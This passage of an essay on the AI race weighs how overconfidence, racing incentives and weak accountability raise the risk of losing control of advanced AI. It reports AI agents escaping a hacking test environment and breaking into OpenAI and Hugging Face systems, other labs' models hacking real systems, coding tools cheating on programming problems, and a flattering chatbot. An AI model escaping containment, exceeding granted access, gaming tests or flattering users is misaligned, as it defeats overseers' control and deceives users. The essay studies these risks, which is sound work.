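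Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. A developer who is 99 per cent sure of keeping control therefore needs evidence that the rest of the field lacks.

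Physicists faced a similar question before the first atomic test, when some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the physicists could calculate the danger from what they knew about nuclear reactions, and concluded it was negligible. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for the goals of an AI system.

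### How a race wears down safety

Even developers who judged the danger perfectly might not avoid it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which no team is overconfident. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
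- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works as intended with probability *s*, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

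Suppose there are two teams, A and B, which know each other's capabilities. A is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6, so B values a success by A at 0.4. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win with any level below 0.5. Winning at just under 0.5 is worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. B will therefore cut its precautions and overtake, unless A cuts its own first. A is secure only once B has nothing to gain by overtaking, which happens at

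*s* = lead ÷ enmity = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

B would now have to go below 0.2 to win, but letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B. So B lets A win, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Both teams would have done better with full precautions. A would still have won, because it is more capable, and the result would have been worth 1 to A and 0.4 to B instead of 0.5 and 0.2. But if A had taken full precautions, B could have gained by cutting its own, so they would have needed an agreement that both could trust.

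The result depends heavily on the size of A's lead. With a lead of 0.6, A could maintain complete safety. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster would be about 83 per cent. Halving the enmity would help as much as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows which team will be ahead. In the table, μ is 1, so the largest possible gap in capability adds exactly as much speed as dropping every precaution.

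| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions, and the risk falls in every case.

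Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because it gives teams reasons to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has to take chances to win, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's can only prepare for an average race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost as little, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but today's companies compare their models every few weeks.

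This complicates Sarah Kreps's case for openness. Letting governments follow one another's progress might prevent a war started by a misunderstanding, but it would also show a leader when it could no longer be careful without risking its lead. Openness about safety methods would not have this drawback.

Nobody can measure enmity or μ for the real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out accidents that teams could learn from and precautions that make a product better, but it leaves out some dangers too. A team that overrated its own safety would run a higher risk than it had chosen. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry about something similar. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials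 in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

### The most optimistic developer

Real developers have to estimate how dangerous their systems are, and honest estimates will differ. Suppose that five developers could each build a certain system and that the true chance of keeping control of it is 70 per cent. Each developer's estimate of that chance is as likely to be too low as too high, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical error, of ten percentage points.

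The average of the five estimates will usually be close to 70 per cent. But the highest of five such estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, so the most optimistic developer will typically put the chance at about 82 per cent. If each developer will go ahead at 80 per cent or more, any one of them has only a 16 per cent chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is

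1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58.

Like leaders who choose war, the developer that went ahead would turn out to be overconfident, even though nobody in the group tended to overestimate.

This is the unilateralist's curse that Rendall and colleagues warn about. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, adapted the idea from a known problem with auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overrates the prize. Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits, and it took only one who thought a few could do little harm.

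Bostrom and colleagues also mention Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later resigned from the American bomb project. He realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and what he told his colleagues started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

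The same problem can prevent a slowdown. If an agreement needs every developer to join, a single developer can block it. The group could then end up racing because one member was unusually sure that its system was safe or that the agreement would fail.

The curse does not apply when nobody can act alone. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its dangers. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines. A law or a majority vote can also prevent anyone from acting alone, but a national law leaves each country free to act on its own, so the most optimistic country decides instead of the most optimistic company.

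Developers can also protect themselves without talking to one another. Each should ask what it would believe if it knew that every other developer had judged the system too dangerous, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where estimates and true values vary by similar amounts, two developers should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least about half a standard deviation above zero, and four only if it is at least a full standard deviation above.

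The calculation changes if the developers' errors are not independent. AI companies use similar methods, read the same research and hire from one another, so they are likely to share some mistakes. The most optimistic company would then stand out less from the others, but all five would be more likely to be wrong together. Their agreement would therefore be less reassuring.

A developer's optimism also doesn't matter if it can't build the system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed worries about safety. Very few of the projects could compete at the frontier today, though more may be able to as methods improve and computing power gets cheaper.

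Finally, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all and that it makes no difference who acts. Racers think it matters a great deal who acts, and one may go ahead even though it fully expects a serious risk, because it fears a rival's victory more. That developer fits the precipice model better. A real race could contain both pressures, with the most optimistic developer setting the pace and the others cutting precautions to keep up.

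Unilateral action has sometimes turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. They say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a society which is too deferential may benefit from a few mavericks. The second point is a reasonable defence of leaking documents or challenging a scientific orthodoxy, but a poor defence of releasing something that nobody can withdraw.

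An outsider judging a developer's confidence should therefore ask how many others could have built the same system but chose not to. If four equally capable companies have looked at similar evidence and stopped, the fifth needs a better reason to continue than its own estimate of the danger.

### Why the case for racing also raises the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant two beliefs held by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if both are true, losing control becomes more harmful and more likely.

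The harm is greater because a system that could defeat every other great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A weaker system might cause a serious accident, but its developers would still have a chance of stopping it.

The system would have to overpower other advanced AI systems as well as today's armies, which again points to a sudden jump in capabilities. That jump makes a loss of control more likely, because control methods that work on one system might fail on another that is many times more capable. A race would also move staff and computing power from control research to capabilities research.

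A leader might pull ahead slowly, which would leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, since rivals would see that they were losing and could steal the technology or attack. Their argument is persuasive if rivals are alert. But a leader with most of the world's advanced chips might still pull ahead over several years, especially if its rivals doubted that superintelligence was possible.

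The argument shows that the danger is greater if the assumptions behind racing are true, but not how great it is. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, yet they conclude that its probability is high, which their argument alone can't establish. If the chance were otherwise one in a million, a thousandfold increase would raise it only to one in a thousand.

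They go on to argue that two governments that understood these dangers would face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these last two payoffs the other way round, but their explanation requires this order.)

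If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so a state would not need much trust in its rival to prefer it.

That conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 for winning alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman think that winning a race alone would still bring a serious risk of disaster. A government that was sure of controlling its AI might value winning alone at 15. It would then prefer to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, and the two states would no longer be in a trust dilemma. Besides making a race dangerous, overconfidence about control can therefore create one between states that would both have held back if they had judged the danger correctly.

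In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. But they also see some hope, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country that solved the control problem would have a similar reason to share the solution, and others would have good reason to adopt it. This outlook is less bleak than the precipice model, where one team's precautions don't help another. But a shared solution helps only if someone finds it in time and rivals can use it without slowing down much.

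### Whether a lead buys caution

The usual reply is that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. The precipice model gives this some support, since the leader's safety in that model rises in direct proportion to its lead. But the lead that matters is over the nearest competitor, which may be in the same country. An American company that is seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company. If it slows down by two months, the United States will still lead China, but the company may fall behind its American rival.

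Miles Brundage's evidence, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, fits this explanation. The companies he described were in the country that was already ahead, yet they had shortened their outside testing and written policies that let them relax safeguards if others did. Brundage argues that if better procedures fully explained the shorter testing, companies would have fixed more of the known or easily found faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that widely used coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on programming problems.

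This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many faults the companies caught in time, and as more people used AI, they would have found more of the faults that remained. Flattery and cheating on code also did limited harm, and developers might be more careful with a system they thought could kill people.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Seven months later, the company offered to let in outside evaluators and called for a slower pace across the industry. It evidently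 still cared about safety but had found a promise to pause alone too hard to keep.

A government could remove the rivalry between American companies by merging them into one project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for this reason, and a single American project would be closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of losing control as high both for such a project and for continued competition between companies. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour an international halt and expect any superintelligence built soon to escape control by default. Someone who thinks alignment is easier would expect a merger to help more.

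The same paper lists as unsolved the question of how a national project would recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. This matters even to people who reject the paper's pessimism, because a lead improves safety only if the people in charge know when to use it. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. If he is right, leaders have to save most of their lead until their systems are nearly dangerous. By then they will have the most to gain from continuing, and they could use up the whole lead if they slightly misjudge how much time remains.

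### The 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI found out that it had misjudged its own systems. AI agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team had earlier seen agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. In late June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

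OpenAI never published odds that the test environment would hold, so nobody can score its forecast. But its staff kept the test running, which suggests that they did not expect a serious breach. They were experts with direct access to the evidence, and they were proved wrong within weeks. The company also found that its training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, so it had misjudged what it was teaching them.

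Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Security staff deal with many alarms, and it is hard to tell whether these people were careless or unlucky without knowing how many similar alarms proved harmless. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The breach also doesn't show that developers would lose control of a superintelligence, because the agents were trying to complete hacking tests and were far from superintelligent.

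It is stronger evidence that developers have been too sure of the methods they already use. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Three leading companies had made similar mistakes about systems much easier to contain than the ones they hope to build. All three had direct experience of their own models, so more experience of the same kind is not enough to make a developer's confidence reliable.

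OpenAI did respond, pausing some of its work and delaying its next model, Astra. Small failures are supposed to help in this way, and war leaders seldom get a warning that does so little damage. But Amodei had warned about these dangers for years, and he was persuaded that the industry should slow down only after a failure at a rival company and unexpectedly fast progress. Developers who wait for that kind of evidence are relying on the first serious failure being small enough to survive.

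## Whether voters, courts and investors restrain overconfident leaders

Leaders who expect to be punished for causing a disaster could learn caution without first going through one. Elected leaders can lose office after a failed war, but political scientists disagree about whether that risk makes them choose their wars more wisely. If it does, people in an AI race who answer to voters, shareholders or judges may deserve more trust than the record of wars as a whole suggests.

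### Why elected leaders might choose better wars

Reiter and Stam (2002) report in *Democracies at War* that democracies have won more than three-quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815. They think this is partly because citizens of democracies make better soldiers, who show more initiative in battle, and partly because elected leaders mostly start wars they are going to win.

Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, explains why this might be so. A president who starts and loses a war runs a high risk of losing office, whereas a dictator can use repression to stay in power. Elected leaders also have better information, because a free press can expose a bad plan and generals promoted on merit can give unwelcome advice without fearing punishment.

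Fear and information affect an overconfident leader differently. Suppose a president counts victory as a gain of 1 and defeat as a loss of 3, because defeat would end her career. If *p* is her chance of winning, attacking is worthwhile only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3,

which means that *p* has to be above 75 per cent. A dictator who counts defeat as a loss of only one-third would attack at anything above 25 per cent. But both of them act on the chance they think they have. If both overestimate it by 20 percentage points, she will attack when her true chance is just over 55 per cent, and he will attack when his is just over 5 per cent. Fear makes her more careful without making her estimate any more accurate. An outsider should therefore expect her to win more often than the dictator, but should still discount her stated odds unless she also has better information.

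Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, tested the theory on all wars between states from 1816 to 1982. They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of victory while holding the others constant. After accounting for strategy, terrain and military capability, they found that democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win them. Democracies that were attacked were also more likely to win, but the relationship was weaker.

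### Doubts about the democratic advantage

Desch (2002) argues in *Democracy and Victory* that most of these wars are unfair tests. In some, the democracy was far more powerful than its enemy. In others, a dictatorship did most of the fighting on the democratic side, or one side cared much more about the outcome. In the usual data, the Second World War is a single democratic victory, although Germany quickly defeated a group of democracies about as strong as itself in 1940 and later suffered about 75 per cent of its casualties fighting the Soviet Union. Desch recounted the wars, excluding the unfair tests and draws.

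| Wars counted | Number | Won by the democratic or more democratic side |
|---|---|---|
| All wars involving a clear democracy | 28 | 82% |
| All wars between a more and a less democratic side | 51 | 71% |
| Fair fights involving a clear democracy | 9 | 67% |
| Fair fights between a more and a less democratic side | 21 | 57% |

The more democratic side won 12 of the 21 fair fights. Coin tosses would give it at least 12 wins about one time in three, so the result is very weak evidence that democracy helps.

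However, Desch's statistics support Reiter and Stam more than he acknowledges. Reiter and Stam's data had 197 entries, each recording how one country did in one war. Desch corrected what he saw as coding errors and kept only the fair fights, which left 34 entries. The estimated effect of democracy stayed almost exactly the same, but the margin of error more than doubled, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. This makes the effect uncertain but doesn't show that it is small.

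He also argues that democracy matters less than almost any other factor in Reiter and Stam's fuller model, but its effect in that model is still large. One extra point on the democracy scale, which runs from −10 to 10, raises an initiator's chance of winning by about 2.7 percentage points. An initiator that would have an even chance in the middle of the scale would have about a 25 per cent chance at the bottom and a 75 per cent chance at the top.

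Another figure in that model is harder for Reiter and Stam to explain. An extra point of democracy raises an attacked country's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points, almost as much as it raises an initiator's. A country under attack has not chosen the war, although it may have chosen to fight rather than give in. If democracies won mainly by choosing their wars well, democracy should help initiators much more than countries under attack.

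Some of the advantage may come from things that tend to go with democracy, such as wealth, secure borders and strong allies. Desch points out that Britain has won about 81 per cent of its wars since 1648, including many it fought long before it became a democracy, while France won 58 per cent. Britain, Israel and the United States account for more than half the entries for the most democratic countries, so the results could depend heavily on the circumstances of those three.

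Desch doubts that dictators fear defeat less than elected leaders do, since a defeated dictator may face exile, prison or death. Reiter replies that elected leaders who lose wars can suffer these fates too. He cites Hein Goemans's finding that defeat makes them more likely to be removed illegally.

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant once he included draws. Reiter warns that critics must apply any new standard of victory to dictatorships as well. If historians counted only lasting strategic gains, for example, Germany's conquests of 1939 to 1941 would count as defeats.

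Downes's main example is the Vietnam War. He finds that President Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew in 1965 that sending more troops would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson sent them anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawing would cause a political backlash and wreck his domestic reforms. Reiter thinks Vietnam may be an exception, and Downes doesn't claim such cases are common.

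But the case shows how voters can make a leader less careful. Suppose that the imaginary president still counts defeat as a loss of 3, but that holding back would now cost her 2. She will attack when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × 3 > −2,

or whenever her chance of winning is above 25 per cent. She is as accountable as before, yet she is now as willing to gamble as the dictator. Her decision to fight also says much less about how confident she is.

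Dictators can also be accountable to others. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks distinguished dictators whom other members of the elite can remove from those whom nobody can. According to her findings, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), civilian dictators who answer to a civilian elite win wars as often as democracies and are no more likely to start military disputes. Dictators who answer to nobody start more disputes, lose more of their wars and are far more likely to stay in power after losing.

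If Weeks is right, a leader who doesn't face elections can still be careful if somebody can remove him. Downes objects that she overlooks civilian leaders who fear their own generals, as in imperial Japan. Those generals might remove a leader for being too cautious. This is much like Johnson's problem, and it means accountability restrains a leader only when the people who can punish him dislike recklessness more than caution.

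### The public debate before the Iraq war

The United States had a free press, an opposition party and months of public argument before it invaded Iraq in 2003. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asks why these checks did so little to correct the government's case for war.

President George W. Bush's administration said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was close to having nuclear ones, was working with al-Qaeda and could not be deterred. Almost none of this proved true, and Kaufmann finds that people inside and outside the government already had the information to refute nearly all of it. In October 2002, for instance, US intelligence agencies judged in an official estimate that Saddam was unlikely to make an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons.

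The administration succeeded partly by presenting Saddam Hussein as a madman who might attack Americans at any moment. Before 2002 the debate had been about stopping Iraq from attacking its neighbours, which the United States seemed able to do. The administration also controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could publish the assessments it liked and suppress the others. Many people trusted the president more than his critics, however good the critics' evidence was. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to counter this, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the public frightened and less sceptical. Kaufmann admits that one case cannot predict the next, but he thinks all these factors except the shock of the attacks are built into the American political system.

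He mentions in a footnote that the administration also promised a short, cheap occupation, and that hardly anyone challenged this before the war. Americans argued about how dangerous Iraq was and neglected to ask how well an invasion would turn out. A public debate about AI could go wrong in the same way if it dealt mostly with how dangerous a Chinese lead would be and assumed that the United States could keep control of whatever it built.

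Secrecy can prevent public debate altogether. Reiter concedes that this is a real problem for his theory, because a government that wants to surprise an enemy can't discuss its plans in public first. In their book, Reiter and Stam argue that democracies behave more like other states when they act covertly, and embark on doomed ventures they would otherwise avoid. The Bay of Pigs landing was one such venture. A secret project to build superintelligence would also escape public debate.

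Even open debate may not help if politicians don't understand the subject. Reiter cites Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, when civilian leaders who knew too little about military affairs relied uncritically on their generals. Politicians deciding about advanced AI may depend just as heavily on the companies that build it. McDermott warns that early supporters of a new technology tend to stress its benefits, particularly when admitting the drawbacks would reduce their profits. Promoters of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, insisted that they could overcome its faults, but crashes killed more than 60 people.

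### Whether an AI race meets the conditions

Accountability seems to restrain leaders when people can see the harm a bad decision does, know whom to blame, have time to punish them, and can get information from someone other than the leader. A war between states often meets these conditions fairly well. An AI race meets them less well, and states and companies fall short in different ways.

A government can't easily hide the deaths of its soldiers, and public support for a war falls as they mount. In an AI race, people see the disadvantages of caution first. A company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, and a government that slows its companies down can see a rival's test scores catch up. The risk of losing control does no visible harm until something goes wrong. Accidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 make the danger easier to see, but the public gets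 no such evidence when a company takes the same risks and is lucky.

Blame is easiest to assign when one person gives the order. A president who launched a national project to build superintelligence would clearly be responsible for it, but one who left AI companies alone could blame them if something went wrong. Each company could say it was only keeping up with the others, and if it had taken many small steps, there might be no single decision to blame anyone for.

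The United States elects a president every four years, but it leads China in AI by only months. If AI research became fully automated and produced superintelligence within months, voters might have no chance to intervene in between. President Trump also can't legally run for another term, so the fear of losing an election restrains him less than it would a first-term president, though he may still care about his party and his reputation. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive quickly, but only if its members see the danger in time.

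After a complete loss of control over AI, there might be no voters or judges left to punish anyone. Leaders would still fear for their own lives, but the threat of punishment would not add to that fear. The threat works better against moderate failures, because institutions can recover from them and assign blame.

Independent information may be the hardest condition to meet. In 2002, critics of the Iraq war could draw on years of weapons inspections and public research. Outsiders can test AI models that companies have released, but they rely on developers for most of what they know about unreleased ones. Governments can also keep their evidence about a foreign rival secret. A state project would combine these problems, because the same officials could control the evidence about both their own AI and the rival's.

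### Who can punish an AI company

Voters don't choose the head of an AI company, but investors, staff, courts and regulators can all punish the company for being reckless, and also for being slow.

Investors have an interest in speed. In September 2026, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Karpf, who has long criticised technology executives' essays, believes that Amodei's worries about AI are sincere but come second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since they did not lead him to delay the sale.

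Investors may tolerate a delay of a few weeks. But a company that delayed for a year might lose its place at the front, and its shareholders could be much less tolerant of that. Those who also own shares in its competitors would have less to lose from a slowdown and more reason to worry about an accident that damaged the whole industry.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does, but only up to what the company has. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model three months early. Early release carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is

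0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

or five times the gain. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

which is half the gain. Its shareholders come out ahead by taking the risk, even if a court would certainly award full damages. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company well from harms it could afford to pay for, such as a faulty product or a moderate data breach. It deters much less from the disasters that matter most in an AI race.

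A regulator can act before the harm happens. Amodei supports laws that would require outside monitoring of AI companies. He has offered to let evaluators into his own company, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. They would depend on the AI company's goodwill, and many might hope to work there, since he has seen it advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

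Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. She argued that the commission could do far more to enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable for harm. This would avoid relying on the companies to write their own rules, and Karpf regards that reliance as the main flaw in Amodei's plan. He suspects Amodei wants only regulations that would favour Anthropic.

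His article is an opinion piece, and a rule that helps Anthropic could still be a good rule. But he is right that a company can withdraw a promise only it enforces, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he did not say voters, courts or investors had forced him to reconsider.

Staff are better placed than any of these outsiders to know what is going on, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. If Amodei is right that rivals took an interest in Anthropic's safety practices because they were losing recruits, staff can punish carelessness. But people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join, and those who do may own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. Staff who want to see their own models succeed could also push for speed.

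### Whether restraint helps a less accountable rival

People who favour racing object that voters and courts can restrain only the developers within their reach. If American companies have to slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead could pass to a government that answers to fewer people. A country could then become less likely to cause a disaster without lowering the overall risk of one.

President John F. Kennedy similarly worried that democracy was at a disadvantage against a system built mainly for war. Past wars give this fear little support. Reiter and Stam think democracy helps countries win, and even Desch, who disagrees with them, finds that it makes little difference. But wars are an imperfect comparison, because a democracy at war can make up for a slow start by mobilising its economy. In an AI race, a delay of a few months might matter more, particularly if automated research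 widened the leader's advantage.

The objection also depends on China's leaders being less restrained. Weeks's work suggests that how restrained they are depends on whether other members of the Communist Party can remove them. She generally places China since 1976 among the regimes whose civilian leaders answer to an elite, which in her data are about as cautious as democracies. That classification has looked less secure since 2018, when China abolished its two-term limit for presidents. McDermott argues that leaders with personal control of a country surround themselves with loyal followers who rarely challenge their judgement, which makes these leaders especially prone to overconfidence about new technology. If China's leader is now in that position, Americans have more reason to fear a Chinese lead, but also more reason to fear his reaction to an American one.

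How much time a country loses by holding its developers to account depends on the rule. A law that requires companies to report dangerous incidents might delay them by a few days. Compulsory waits of two or three months between models could use up the whole American lead, unless China slowed down too. Fear of losing the race is therefore a fair argument against long compulsory delays in one country alone, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report dangerous incidents.

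## Devil's advocates, premortems and outside review

Leaders can also try to correct their own judgement before they act. They can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan, hold a premortem (in which planners assume the plan has failed and write down why), or let outsiders check their reasoning. These methods usually take hours or weeks, so a country that uses them gives up little of its lead. Psychologists have tested devil's advocates and premortems, though mostly on people with nothing at stake.

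### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a typical experiment on devil's advocacy, people read about a company's problem and an expert's recommendation for solving it. Some also read a critique of the recommendation, and then everyone makes a decision. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk did a meta-analysis of such experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research had found a similar benefit from dialectical inquiry, in which somebody draws up a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

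*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested teams whose members each knew different facts and had to pool them to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but their members got along less well, which could make a decision harder to carry out. AI companies have to pool knowledge too. For example, different groups of OpenAI staff saw the early warnings of the 2026 breach.

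These experiments compare a devil's advocate with no opposition. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared one with a person who sincerely disagreed, in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, but the experimenters had written all their arguments in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some sessions a third argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he used the same arguments in both cases. Participants who thought he was playing a part mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

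*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people thought of, and how good they were, when they faced either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The first kind kept his real opinion hidden, the second openly disagreed with the position he had to defend, and the third openly agreed with it. The sincere dissenter worked better than all three. Labelling someone a devil's advocate therefore seems to make their dissent less effective, even when they believe what they are saying.

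In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's thinking and that they can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a dissenter can free other people to speak even if the dissenter is wrong.

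Schwenk and Nemeth can both be right, because a devil's advocate may be better than no dissenter but worse than a colleague who really thinks the plan will fail. These experiments measured the quality of people's thinking and decisions, but did not test whether people who had heard a dissenter estimated the odds more accurately.

### George Ball and Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, opposed sending American troops to fight in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a memorandum of more than 60 pages that questioned the assumptions behind American policy. On 1 July 1965 he warned President Lyndon Johnson that nobody could promise victory, however many hundreds of thousands of troops the United States sent. Three weeks later Johnson met his advisers to discuss a large increase and gave Ball time to make his full case. Ball predicted a long war that the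 United States could not win. The other advisers replied that withdrawing would destroy America's credibility, and on 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising the American force in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. It later passed 500,000, and more than 58,000 Americans died.

Johnson called Ball his devil's advocate. Ball wrote in his memoirs that the label gave the White House an innocent explanation if outsiders heard that a senior official opposed the war. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, thought the arrangement made everyone comfortable, because Ball felt he had done his duty and his colleagues felt they had listened to the other side. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the label may also have made it easier for Ball's colleagues to treat his arguments as role-playing.

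But dissent can correct a leader's estimate of the odds without changing how much he is willing to risk. A better hearing might not have changed Johnson's decision, since his senior officials already expected a stalemate and he feared the political consequences of withdrawing.

### The Israeli unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen their armies gathering but was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. After the war, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit's Aramaic nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, roughly means "the opposite is more likely." Its officers could write papers contradicting the accepted view and send them directly to senior decision-makers.

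In 2023 the accepted view was that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, did not want a major war. Israeli news organisations later reported that the head of the unit had questioned this view in several warnings in the weeks before 7 October. On that day Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took about 250 hostages.

Sincere dissent also failed. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an Israeli signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an invasion plan that the Israeli army had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

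It is easy to blame the people who ignored these warnings, but a unit whose job is to disagree will often be wrong. Suppose that it issues a warning in 80 per cent of the months before an attack and in 20 per cent of all other months, and that the chance of an attack in any given month is 1 per cent. After a warning, the chance is

(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04.

A 4 per cent chance of a massacre is enough to justify moving more soldiers to the border, even though a leader who ignores the warning will be right 96 per cent of the time. A devil's advocate is therefore more useful if leaders have decided in advance on some easy precautions to take after a warning, even one they doubt.

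### Premortems

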